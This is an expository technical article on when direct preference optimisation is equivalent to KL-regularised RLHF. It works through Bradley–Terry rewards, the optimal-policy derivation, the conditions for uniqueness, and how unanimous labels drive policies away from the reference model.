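# When direct preference optimisation is equivalent to KL-regularised RLHF

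## Two ways to train on preferences, and what "equivalent" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both train a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers usually apply either method after the model has learned from a large body of text and then from examples of good answers. Both methods use the same kind of data, called a preference dataset. To build it, the model produces two responses to each prompt, and a person marks the better one. Each entry contains the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l (for "win" and "lose").

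RLHF trains a language model on the dataset in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives every response a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring responses while staying close to the model it started from. DPO has a single stage, in which developers adjust the language model directly on the pairs, using a supervised loss of the kind used for classifiers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived that loss from RLHF, and people have called the two methods equivalent ever since. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF, but rates DPO's generalisation to unfamiliar inputs as weak and RLHF's as strong. Both statements can be true, because sharing an objective concerns where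 the exact optimum lies, while the ratings concern models that people have trained.

### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison is not a score. To get from one to the other, both methods normally assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

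P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of an article, and summary A has a reward of 2 while summary B has a reward of 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. It would win about 95 with a gap of 3, and 50 with no gap. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73, since the formula uses only the difference. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can therefore determine rewards only up to an additive constant for that prompt.

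To fit a reward model, developers minimise the reward-model loss, which is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response higher by 1, 0.69 if it scores both the same, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected response higher by 1. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) notes that adding the same constant to every reward leaves this loss unchanged, so it fixes the level by setting the average score of human-written demonstrations to zero.

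### The KL-regularised objective and PPO

For the second stage it helps to see the language model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The KL-regularised objective is

J(π) = expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses that π itself produces. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to π_ref: the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as π favours responses that π_ref rarely gives. Researchers call it the reverse KL because π, the policy in training, comes first. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing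 onto a single high-reward answer.

The coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence from π_ref. In a simple example, there are only two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, π_ref gives each a probability of one half, and β is 1. A policy that stays at one half scores 0.50. A policy that always gives the better response receives a reward of 1 minus a penalty of log 2, about 0.69, so it scores 0.31. The best policy gives the better response 73 per cent of the time and scores 0.62. That percentage matches the Bradley–Terry probability for a reward gap of 1 because β is 1 and π_ref gives both responses equal probability. At β = 0.1 the best policy gives the better response almost always, and at β = 10 only 52.5 per cent of the time.

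A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so developers optimise J by sampling. The algorithm they have used most is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts from the score β times the log-ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. PPO then updates the policy in a limited step to make responses that did better than expected more probable, and the cycle repeats with responses from the updated policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the sampling is unavoidable because the reverse KL is an average over the policy's own output. Xiao and colleagues count four models in memory at once for this procedure, compared with two for DPO.

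PPO is one algorithm for maximising the objective J, not the objective itself. When theorists write "the PPO solution", they mean the policy that maximises J exactly. An actual PPO run only approximates that policy, sometimes not very closely.

### The DPO loss

The DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probability for a response. The implicit reward is positive for a response that has become more probable than it was under π_ref, and negative for one that has become less probable. The loss falls as the implicit reward of the preferred response rises above that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues describe each gradient step as raising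 the log-probability of y_w and lowering that of y_l, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. The computation needs no new samples and no separate reward model.

The DPO loss depends on the two implicit rewards only through their difference. Suppose π_ref gives both responses a probability of 2 per cent, and β is 1. If training moves the preferred response y_w to 4 per cent and the other to 1 per cent, the implied Bradley–Terry probability that y_w wins is 0.8. If training moves them to 1 per cent and 0.25 per cent, that probability and the loss are the same, although y_w is now half as likely as it was under π_ref. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats DPO as a problem of predicting preferences. A low loss means that the policy has shifted the odds between the two responses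 in the right direction relative to the reference policy. It does not guarantee that either response has become more likely, or that the model's output has improved.

### RLHF with the true reward and with a fitted one

The literature uses two different rewards in the objective J. Song and colleagues use r*, the true reward assumed to underlie people's choices, to state the goal of training. When they describe the procedure, they use r̂, the reward that a reward model has learned from the dataset. The true reward is seldom available outside controlled experiments, such as one by Rafailov and colleagues in which a sentiment classifier both labels the pairs and serves as the true reward.

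The difference shows up even in a small example. Suppose ten people compare summaries A and B, whose true rewards are again 2 and 1. About one time in six, A will win exactly nine of the ten comparisons. The reward gap that best fits this result is log 9, about 2.2, while the true gap is 1. Suppose also that A and B are the only possible responses, that π_ref gives each a probability of one half, and that β is 1. Maximising J with the true reward then gives A a probability of 0.73. Maximising it with the fitted reward gives 0.90, as does minimising the DPO loss on the same ten labels. As the number of labels grows, A's share of wins approaches 73 per cent, and the probabilities from the fitted reward and DPO both approach 0.73.

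On these ten labels, DPO matches one version of RLHF exactly and differs from the other by 17 points, entirely because there is too little data. Two-stage RLHF with a fitted reward is the natural counterpart of DPO, since both learn from the same pairs. It has a difficulty that doesn't appear in the example, because the example has only two responses. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues observe in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that RLHF relies on the reward model to generalise from the collected data to whatever the policy samples later. On their account, DPO avoids that approximation but keeps the other one they identify, that pairwise preferences can be replaced with a reward for each response.

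Papers do not always compare DPO with the same version of RLHF. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) use an RLHF policy that maximises the objective with a fitted reward, r̂, then evaluate both it and the DPO policy by the value of J under the true reward, r*. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence holds only for some reference policies, and they state their condition in terms of r*. A disagreement between two such papers may be about the difference between r* and r̂ and have little to do with DPO itself.

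### Three claims with one name

When someone calls DPO and RLHF equivalent, the claim may be any of these:

- The ideal optimum is the same. With unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, both methods arrive at the policy that maximises J under the true reward.
- The minimisers on a given dataset are the same. For a particular finite list of pairs, the policies that minimise the DPO loss are exactly the ones that two-stage RLHF can return if both of its stages reach their optimum.
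- The trained models are the same. If a developer runs DPO and PPO on real networks for a realistic time, the resulting models behave alike.

The two methods can have the same ideal optimum but different minimisers on a particular dataset, because a finite dataset may not determine everything that unlimited data would. Even when the exact solutions agree, real training runs can produce different policies, since PPO works from noisy samples and developers stop both methods before they converge.

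Rafailov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms", and in the abstract of the NeurIPS version that the RLHF problem "can be optimized exactly with a single stage of policy training". A DPO run never computes J, so their argument relies on a change of variables. For any reward, the policy that maximises J has a known formula, and inverting that formula gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities in terms of the policy alone. A policy that reproduces the true probabilities for all pairs is then the optimal one. This supports the claim about the ideal optimum, under conditions that the derivation makes explicit. Shi and colleagues prove a version of it in which both methods reach the maximum value of J, given unlimited data and model classes that contain both the true reward and the optimal policy.

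For a finite dataset, the change of variables shows only that the DPO loss is a reward-model loss written in other terms, so both have the same lowest value. Two problems can share a lowest value without sharing all their solutions. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that every exact solution of two-stage RLHF also minimises the DPO loss, but that a policy minimising the DPO loss need not be a solution of two-stage RLHF. Their counterexample uses a response with zero probability under π_ref, so it does not settle the case where every response has positive probability. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the solutions coincide for any number of preference pairs when the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards and the best policy overall is among those available. The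 two theorems rest on different assumptions, so they can both be right.

The claim about trained models has the least support, and the evidence against it begins in the original paper. Rafailov and colleagues write that "DPO and PPO optimize the same objective" but report that DPO did so more efficiently. In 22 training runs across the methods on a sentiment task, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence from the reference policy. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent. Xu and colleagues found the reverse. Once they had identified which details of PPO matter, including large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the policy, PPO outperformed DPO in all their experiments, from dialogue to competitive programming. Swamy and colleagues, looking across academic, industrial and open-source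 comparisons, also find that two-stage training with fresh samples tends to perform better.

These results disagree about which method is better, but any one of them shows that trained models can differ. They are much weaker evidence about the ideal optimum. In the sentiment task, DPO did better even than PPO runs that used the true reward. No policy can score higher on J than its exact maximiser, so those PPO runs had probably not reached the optimum.

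## The case where the equivalence holds: every response compared, unlimited data

DPO and RLHF have the same ideal optimum under a few conditions. Let π* be the policy that maximises J under the true reward r*. If the conditions hold, π* is the only minimiser of the DPO loss averaged over unlimited data. The change of variables by Rafailov and colleagues shows that π* reproduces people's preferences perfectly, but not that it is the only policy that does. Proving uniqueness takes a further argument about which responses people have compared.

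### The policy that maximises J

Take a single prompt x, and suppose that the number of possible responses is finite, as it is for a language model with a maximum output length. For that prompt the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r*(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The reward can go inside the logarithm, because r* is the same as β log exp(r*/β). The square bracket then becomes

−β log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β) ] ).

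The denominator is the reference probability of the response, scaled up or down according to its reward. These scaled values do not usually add up to one. Their sum is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β),

and dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of this distribution, the objective is simply

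J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward, β and the reference policy, but not on π. The policy therefore affects J only through its divergence from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the highest possible score is β log Z(x). In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, Z is (e + 1)/2, or about 1.86, and its logarithm is about 0.62, which matches the best policy's score.

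This step assumes that rewards are finite, β is positive, and π* is among the available policies. Rafailov and colleagues meet the last condition by allowing every distribution over responses, but any smaller class that contains π* has the same maximiser.

### Writing the preferences in terms of the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward:

r*(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

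The first term on the right is the implicit reward of π*, so the true reward of every response is its implicit reward plus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. The inversion requires π_ref to have full support. If π_ref gives a response zero probability, so does π*, and the reward can't be recovered from their ratio because it is undefined.

On its own this formula is of little practical use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give. Rafailov and colleagues note that it is expensive even to estimate. The Bradley–Terry model removes the difficulty, because it uses only the difference between the rewards of y₁ and y₂. Both rewards contain the term β log Z(x), since both responses answer the same prompt, and the subtraction cancels it:

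P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log [π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] ).

If people compared answers to two different prompts, the two partition functions would differ and would not cancel. The right-hand side is the probability that the DPO loss assigns to a preference, with π* in place of the policy being trained. The two match only if DPO uses the same π_ref and β as the objective J.

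Rafailov and colleagues also explain why losing Z(x) does no harm. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x). Their first lemma is that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities, as noted earlier, and their second is that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies both each scaled probability and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), which leaves π* unchanged. The optimal policy therefore does not depend on the part of the reward that comparisons cannot determine.

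They also prove that, with full support, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that is the implicit reward of some policy, namely the one for which Z(x) equals 1. Implicit rewards can therefore represent any pattern of Bradley–Terry preferences, provided that the policy can be any distribution. The same results hold for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings. The additive constant does not change the exact optimum, but it can still affect a PPO run. Rafailov and colleagues point out that without a suitable baseline to subtract from the reward, the gradient estimates can be very noisy.

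Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reach the same optimum by another route, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) summarises. They compare each response from the policy with a second response drawn from a fixed distribution. Their objective is the average log-odds that the policy's response is preferred, minus the usual KL penalty. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds equal the difference between the two rewards, so averaging over the second response only subtracts the same constant from the reward of every policy response. The maximiser is again π*, whichever distribution the second response comes from. As the survey notes, this result too depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

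### Why no other policy minimises the loss

Rafailov and colleagues cite a consistency result for the Bradley–Terry model at this point but do not work through the remaining step, which is short enough to give in full.

The population loss is the DPO loss averaged over unlimited data, in which each pair appears with some frequency w and people label it both ways at their true rates. Let p be the true probability that y₁ beats y₂, and let q be the probability that the policy implies, which is σ of the difference between the two implicit rewards. The pair then contributes w times

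−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures how much people disagree about the pair, and no policy can reduce it. The second term is the divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities p and q. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this decomposition for reward models in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give the DPO version in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

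Substituting π* makes the divergence zero on every pair, so the lowest possible loss is the average of the H(p) terms. Any other policy that achieves this loss must also have q = p on every compared pair. Since σ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities mean equal differences, so the minimisers are exactly the policies whose implicit-reward differences match the true reward differences on every compared pair. Finite rewards matter again here because no policy with positive probabilities can produce an infinite difference. Wills and colleagues show that the best prediction for a pair is the log-odds of its win rate, which is infinite when the rate is 0 or 1.

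Matching the compared pairs is not yet the same as being π*. To get there, the comparisons have to be connected, so that a chain of compared pairs links any two responses to the prompt. If people have compared A with B and B with C, the reward difference between A and C is the sum of the other two, even if nobody has compared A with C directly. Adding differences along chains in this way shows that the implicit reward of every response must equal r*(x, y) + c for a single constant c. In terms of probabilities,

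π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β) · exp(c/β).

A policy's probabilities sum to one. The right-hand side sums to Z(x) · exp(c/β), so c must be −β log Z(x), and the policy is π*. The partition function that cancelled out of the loss appears in c, but DPO never has to compute it because a language model's probabilities sum to one automatically.

For n responses, n − 1 well-chosen pairs are enough. When the comparisons fall into separate groups, each group has its own constant, and requiring probabilities to sum to one is not enough to determine them all. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses the extreme case, where no response appears in more than one pair. DPO can then adjust the gap within each pair independently of the others, and the data do not determine how much probability one pair should have relative to another.

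Real datasets are much closer to that extreme than to full connection. In the sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each film-review opening and used all six pairs among them. These comparisons connect the four continuations to one another but not to any other possible continuation. What a trained model learns about the rest comes from how the neural network generalises, which the proof does not cover.

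### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1. Their rewards are 0, log 2 (about 0.69) and log 4 (about 1.39). The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the responses with higher rewards are less likely.

With β = 1, exp(r*/β) is 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to Z = 1.9. Dividing by 1.9 gives the optimum:

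π* = (0.263, 0.316, 0.421).

Its score on J is log 1.9, about 0.64. The reference policy scores 0.49. Always giving C, the best response, scores −0.22, because the KL penalty for never giving the other two exceeds the reward gained.

DPO starts from win rates, without access to the rewards or Z. Under Bradley–Terry, the win rates are 2/3 for B over A, 2/3 for C over B, and 4/5 for C over A. A win rate of 2/3 is odds of 2 to 1, so the policy must double the reference odds of B against A, which are 0.3/0.5, making B 1.2 times as likely as A. Doubling the reference odds of C against B makes C 1.33 times as likely as B, and so 1.6 times as likely as A. The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 1 : 1.2 : 1.6, and scaling them to sum to one gives 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421 again.

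That calculation used only two of the three win rates. The third, 4/5 for C over A, gives odds of 4 to 1, which is the product of the other two odds. With any other value, no set of rewards could have fit all three win rates. If the data contains equal numbers of each pair, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 at the reference policy to 0.591 at the optimum, π*. The remaining loss comes from disagreement among the labellers.

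### Which conditions are necessary

All the conditions together are sufficient. They differ in what happens when one of them fails and the others hold.

| Condition | Is it necessary for DPO to return π*? |
|---|---|
| Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model | No, but without it a match is a coincidence |
| Rewards are finite | Yes: a win rate of 0 or 1 would need an infinite implicit-reward gap |
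| π_ref has full support | Yes, if every response is compared: the loss is undefined for a compared response with zero reference probability |
| Both methods use the same fixed π_ref and β | Not strictly: two differences can cancel, but a difference in only one cannot, unless all rewards are equal |
| The policy class contains π* | Yes: DPO cannot return a policy outside the class |
| Comparisons are connected | Yes for a tabular policy, but not for every smaller class |
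| Labels are unlimited | No, but a finite sample matches the true rates only by luck |
| Training finds the global minimum | Yes: π* is the only minimiser |

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the equation that the DPO minimiser satisfies when responses come from a sampling distribution μ. For each response, the policy's predicted average win rate against responses drawn from μ must equal the actual average under human preferences. When μ and π_ref both have full support, exactly one policy satisfies this equation, whether or not the preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

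A policy can match each response's average win rate without matching the win rate for every pair. In the three-response example, suppose the win rates were 0.617 for B over A, 0.617 for C over B and 0.85 for C over A. No rewards can produce these win rates. Compared with the original rates, each response gains five percentage points against one opponent and loses five against the other. If every pair appears equally often, the averages are unchanged and the minimiser is still (0.263, 0.316, 0.421). If the pairs appeared with unequal frequencies, the minimiser would generally change.

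Pukdee and colleagues built a larger case of this kind with synthetic data. As they raised the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned reward fell from about 0.25 to 0.07, even though no reward fitted the preferences exactly. The error in predicted win probabilities also fell, but at the largest sample it was still 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the preferences did follow Bradley–Terry.

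The condition on π_ref and β is easy to break without noticing. If DPO used β = 2 in the example while RLHF used β = 1, DPO would return (0.378, 0.320, 0.302), less than halfway from the reference policy to π* for response C. A second DPO run with β = 2, using that policy as its starting point and new reference, would return π* exactly, because the differences in β and reference policy cancel. Xu and colleagues also broke the condition by using a slowly moving reference model in their PPO experiments, so they compared DPO with a method that optimises a somewhat different objective.

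Connection is necessary for a tabular policy because nothing else links one response's probability to another's. Other models link responses through their structure. If the implicit reward is a weighted sum of features such as length and politeness, enough varied comparisons can determine the weights, and therefore the reward of a response that nobody has compared. Pukdee and colleagues show that in such a linear model, the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features plays the role of connection. It is positive, roughly, when the comparisons vary the features in every direction.

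In the example, eleven labels would be enough, rather than an unlimited number, if B won two of three comparisons against A, C won two of three against B, and C won four of five against A. The chance of drawing exactly those results is about 8 per cent. Larger samples are less likely to match these proportions exactly but much more likely to come close.

### Do the pairs have to come from the optimal policy?

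Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) propose a condition that is missing from the table. They write in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that maximum-likelihood estimation of the optimal policy "requires labeled preference pairs sampled from that policy". They argue that DPO cannot supply such pairs because it has no reward model to approximate the optimal policy in advance, and that even training on pairs sampled from the supervised fine-tuned model is "not strictly MLE". If this were right, the equivalence would fail for practically every preference dataset in use.

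Their reason is that learning π* is a density-estimation problem, and ordinary density estimation raises the probability of the samples it is given, so samples from a different distribution lead to the wrong answer. But the DPO likelihood has a different form. The probability of an entry in the dataset is the probability of drawing that prompt and those two responses, multiplied by the probability of the label given the prompt and responses. Only the second factor depends on the policy being trained, so the first, which contains the sampling distribution, drops out of the maximisation. Pukdee and colleagues make the same distinction between generative training, which models the whole entry, and discriminative training, which models only the label.

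The proof above also implies that the choice of sampling distribution does not change the minimiser. The sampling distribution enters the population loss only through the frequencies w, and each w multiplies a divergence that is zero at π*. Changing the frequencies changes how much an error on a given pair adds to the loss, but π* makes no errors. In the example, A against B makes up 48 per cent of comparisons between different responses when sampling from the reference policy, and 25 per cent when sampling from π*. The share for B against C rises from 19 to 41 per cent. The win rates and the minimiser are the same in both cases. Gopalan and colleagues find that comparison frequencies affect the exact solution only when the policy class cannot express the true reward. Liu and colleagues themselves note in describing their method that the equation linking preferences to π* "does not depend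 on the distribution of" the two responses.

So the claim is wrong about the ideal optimum, but Liu and colleagues' experiments concern trained models, where sampling can matter. They train an 11-billion-parameter reward-ranking model on human comparisons and sample 64 responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model. They reject some of these responses so that the rest approximately follow the optimal policy for the learned reward. The reward model labels pairs of the remaining responses, and they train a 770-million-parameter model on those pairs. They report that both human raters and models preferred the results to DPO's on summarisation and dialogue.

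That result is compatible with the proof, since the labels were finite and the policy was far from tabular. The improvement over ordinary DPO cannot be attributed to sampling alone, because the labels also come from a model instead of from people. Liu and colleagues also use different KL coefficients by default, 0.5 when sampling and 0.05 in the loss. If the labels followed the learned rewards exactly, the optimal policy for β = 0.05 would minimise the loss, but the samples approximate the optimal policy for β = 0.5.

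Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) propose a nearly opposite requirement in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*. They call DPO "consistent" because its responses come from π_ref, the policy in the KL term, and they call methods that sample from elsewhere inconsistent. This requirement is also unnecessary for ordinary DPO, for the same reason. Their main subject, however, is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which applies the DPO loss to pairs that nobody has compared, always treating a human-written answer as preferred and the model's own as rejected.

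In SPIN, a response's source determines its label. Pukdee and colleagues show that if winners come from a distribution p₊ and losers independently from p₋, the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model with reward log(p₊/p₋), so changing the source of the losers changes the reward. With β = 1, the minimiser of the DPO loss is proportional to π_ref · p₊/p₋. This equals the human distribution p₊ only when the losers come from π_ref, so Alami and colleagues are right to want the losers' distribution to match π_ref in SPIN. In ordinary DPO, a person judges each pair after it is sampled, so the sampling distribution does not affect the optimum as long as the judgement depends only on the prompt and the two responses.

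With a finite number of labels, the choice of pairs affects how quickly the estimate approaches π*. Suppose the three-response example has 1,000 labels, split between A against B and B against C. With 500 each, the standard error of the estimated reward gap between B and C is about 0.09. With 990 for A against B and 10 for B against C, it is about 0.67, almost as large as the true gap of 0.69. The estimate approaches π* under either split, but the second needs about fifty times as many labels to measure that gap equally well.

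Pukdee and colleagues measure this effect by the connectivity degree. A smaller connectivity degree gives a larger bound on the estimation error. For a tabular model, it is the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, a standard measure of how hard it is to cut a network in two. In the example, it is 1 when all three pairs are compared equally often, and 0.5 when people compare only A with B and B with C, in equal numbers. It falls to about 0.015 if the split between those two pairs is 99 to 1, and to 0 if C never appears.

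Sampling from π* does not generally maximise this quantity. When β is small, π* gives nearly all its probability to a few high-reward responses, so the others rarely appear. In a synthetic experiment with 16 possible responses, Pukdee and colleagues varied how strongly the sampling of rejected responses favoured high or low rewards. Connectivity was low at both extremes, and ranking accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low. But they weighted all responses equally when measuring accuracy, so the test understates the value of samples from near π* to a developer who cares mostly about the responses the final policy will produce.

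Accuracy tracked connectivity less closely on real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, one of the four. Two datasets that emphasise safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to the test data and gave accuracies of 74 and 75 per cent. SHP had the highest connectivity and reached 78 per cent. UltraFeedback's own training pairs had lower connectivity than SHP but gave the highest accuracy, 82 per cent. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the larger reward gaps those pairs produced.

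## One pair with a unanimous label: how finite data cancels the KL penalty

The uniqueness proof needs every win rate to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Finite datasets routinely break that condition, because a pair that only one person has judged has a recorded win rate of exactly 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that if every recorded comparison of two responses favours y over y′, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives y′ probability zero for any positive β, even though the objective still includes the KL penalty.

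The penalty weakens gradually as the win rate approaches 1. Suppose y and y′ are the only responses and π_ref gives each a probability of one half. For y′ to keep at least 10 per cent of the probability, β must be 0.63 or more if the win rate is 0.8, 2.1 if it is 0.99, and 4.2 if it is 0.9999. No β is large enough if the win rate is 1.

### The DPO loss on a single pair

The same thing happens in the DPO loss without any mention of rewards. Let h be the log-ratio gap,

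h = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − log[π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)].

If y won the only comparison, the loss on the pair is

−log σ(βh) = log(1 + e^(−βh)).

The loss is positive for every finite h and keeps falling towards zero as h goes to infinity. A language model gives every response nonzero probability, so it can always reduce the loss further by making y′ less likely relative to y.

The smaller β is, the further the policy has moved from the reference at a given loss. A loss of 0.01 requires βh to be about 4.6. With the two equally likely responses, y′ then has a probability of 39 per cent at β = 10, 1 per cent at β = 1, and about one in 10²⁰ at β = 0.1. Further training lowers all three probabilities, because the loss can still fall below 0.01. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves that the gap diverges on every pair, for any β, when no response appears in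 more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response, so a larger β can slow the divergence but not prevent it.

A policy that always gives y has a lower J than the optimal policy. Suppose the true win rate is 0.8, the rewards are log 4 (about 1.39) and 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives y 80 per cent of the time and scores 0.92. Always giving y scores 0.69, the same as the reference policy that training started from. At β = 10, always giving y scores −5.5, while the reference policy still scores 0.69.

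Unanimous labels do not always have this effect. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each. All three labels are unanimous, but the three gaps around the cycle must sum to zero, so they cannot all grow, and the DPO loss has its minimum at the reference policy. For a tabular policy, some gap diverges exactly when the responses can be split into two groups that were compared at least once, with the same group winning every comparison between them. Raising the whole winning group relative to the other then keeps lowering the loss, however large the gap becomes. An isolated pair with one label always meets this condition.

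*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in the gradient. Part of each update is divided by the response's current probability, so a rejected response that is already rare can keep getting rarer throughout training. The largest updates go to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order, and Houliston and colleagues expect mislabelled pairs to be among them.

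### How often mild preferences produce unanimous labels

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use a true win rate of 0.8 to show that the problem does not depend on extreme preferences. The chance that all n labels on a pair agree is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true win rate:

| Labels on the pair | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 52% | 86% |
| 5 | 9% | 33% | 77% |
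| 10 | 0.6% | 11% | 60% |

With ten labels at p = 0.8, the most likely result is an 8–2 split, which gives a finite fitted reward gap of log 4, the true value. A single label always gives an infinite gap, and one time in five that gap favours the worse response.

Most preference data seems to belong in the top row of the table. A dataset entry usually records a single verdict, naming one preferred and one rejected response. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* expects "one (or at most a few)" annotations per pair in many practical situations. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, write that deterministic preferences occur "in most cases", which is more plausible for recorded labels than for people's preferences. Neither paper counts labels dataset by dataset.

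Estimates of label noise are better evidence that the underlying preferences are mild. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise in preference labels at 20 to 40 per cent, and *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites work that puts it above 25 per cent in HH-RLHF. If noise means that another judgement would go the other way, a rate of 20 to 40 per cent corresponds to win rates between 0.6 and 0.8. Some of the noise is plain error, so the correspondence is rough.

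The distortion from a unanimous label also depends on β. At β = 0.1 and a true win rate of 0.8, the optimal policy gives y′ about one time in a million, so a correct unanimous label changes little. The distortion is much larger for close pairs. If the true win rate is 0.51, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives y about 60 per cent of the time, but training on a single label pushes that share towards 100 per cent, or towards zero if the label favours y′.

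### Whether RLHF escapes the problem

An unregularised reward model has the same problem. Its loss on the pair is the DPO loss with the reward gap g in place of βh, so it also approaches zero only as g goes to infinity. For any finite g, the second stage of RLHF, if solved exactly, returns a policy with a log-ratio gap of g/β. If DPO stops at the same loss, it has the same gap, so the two methods return the same policy in the two-response case. In the limit, both give y′ zero probability.

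Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage RLHF share an optimal policy whenever the reward-model loss has a finite minimiser, even if preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry. When the data is a single unanimous pair, the loss has no finite minimiser, so that result does not apply and there are no minimisers to compare. The two methods then agree only in a degenerate limit.

In practice the two methods can still behave differently, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to how people train reward models. They say that when recorded win rates are 0 or 1, "the reward function ends up being underfit". Developers also regularise it. DPO has no separate reward model, so it "loses the regularisation of the policy that the underfitted reward function affords". *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the point and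 adds that DPO may converge to deterministic behaviour.

Adding a penalty of 0.05g² to the reward-model loss for the single label makes the best reward gap finite, at about 1.63. The second stage then gives y 84 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 54 per cent at β = 10, so β again controls how far the policy moves. The same penalty on DPO's implicit-reward gap would produce the same two policies. Developers can therefore add regularisation to either method, though practical RLHF usually has it and plain DPO does not.

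*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* argues that any real-valued reward model provides some regularisation because its rewards are finite. This guarantee is weak because DPO's implicit rewards are also finite at every step of training. The paper's experiments are more informative because they add a reward model to DPO without adding reinforcement learning. The reward model learns from the pairs, and the policy then learns to match the reward model's differences in reward on the same pairs.

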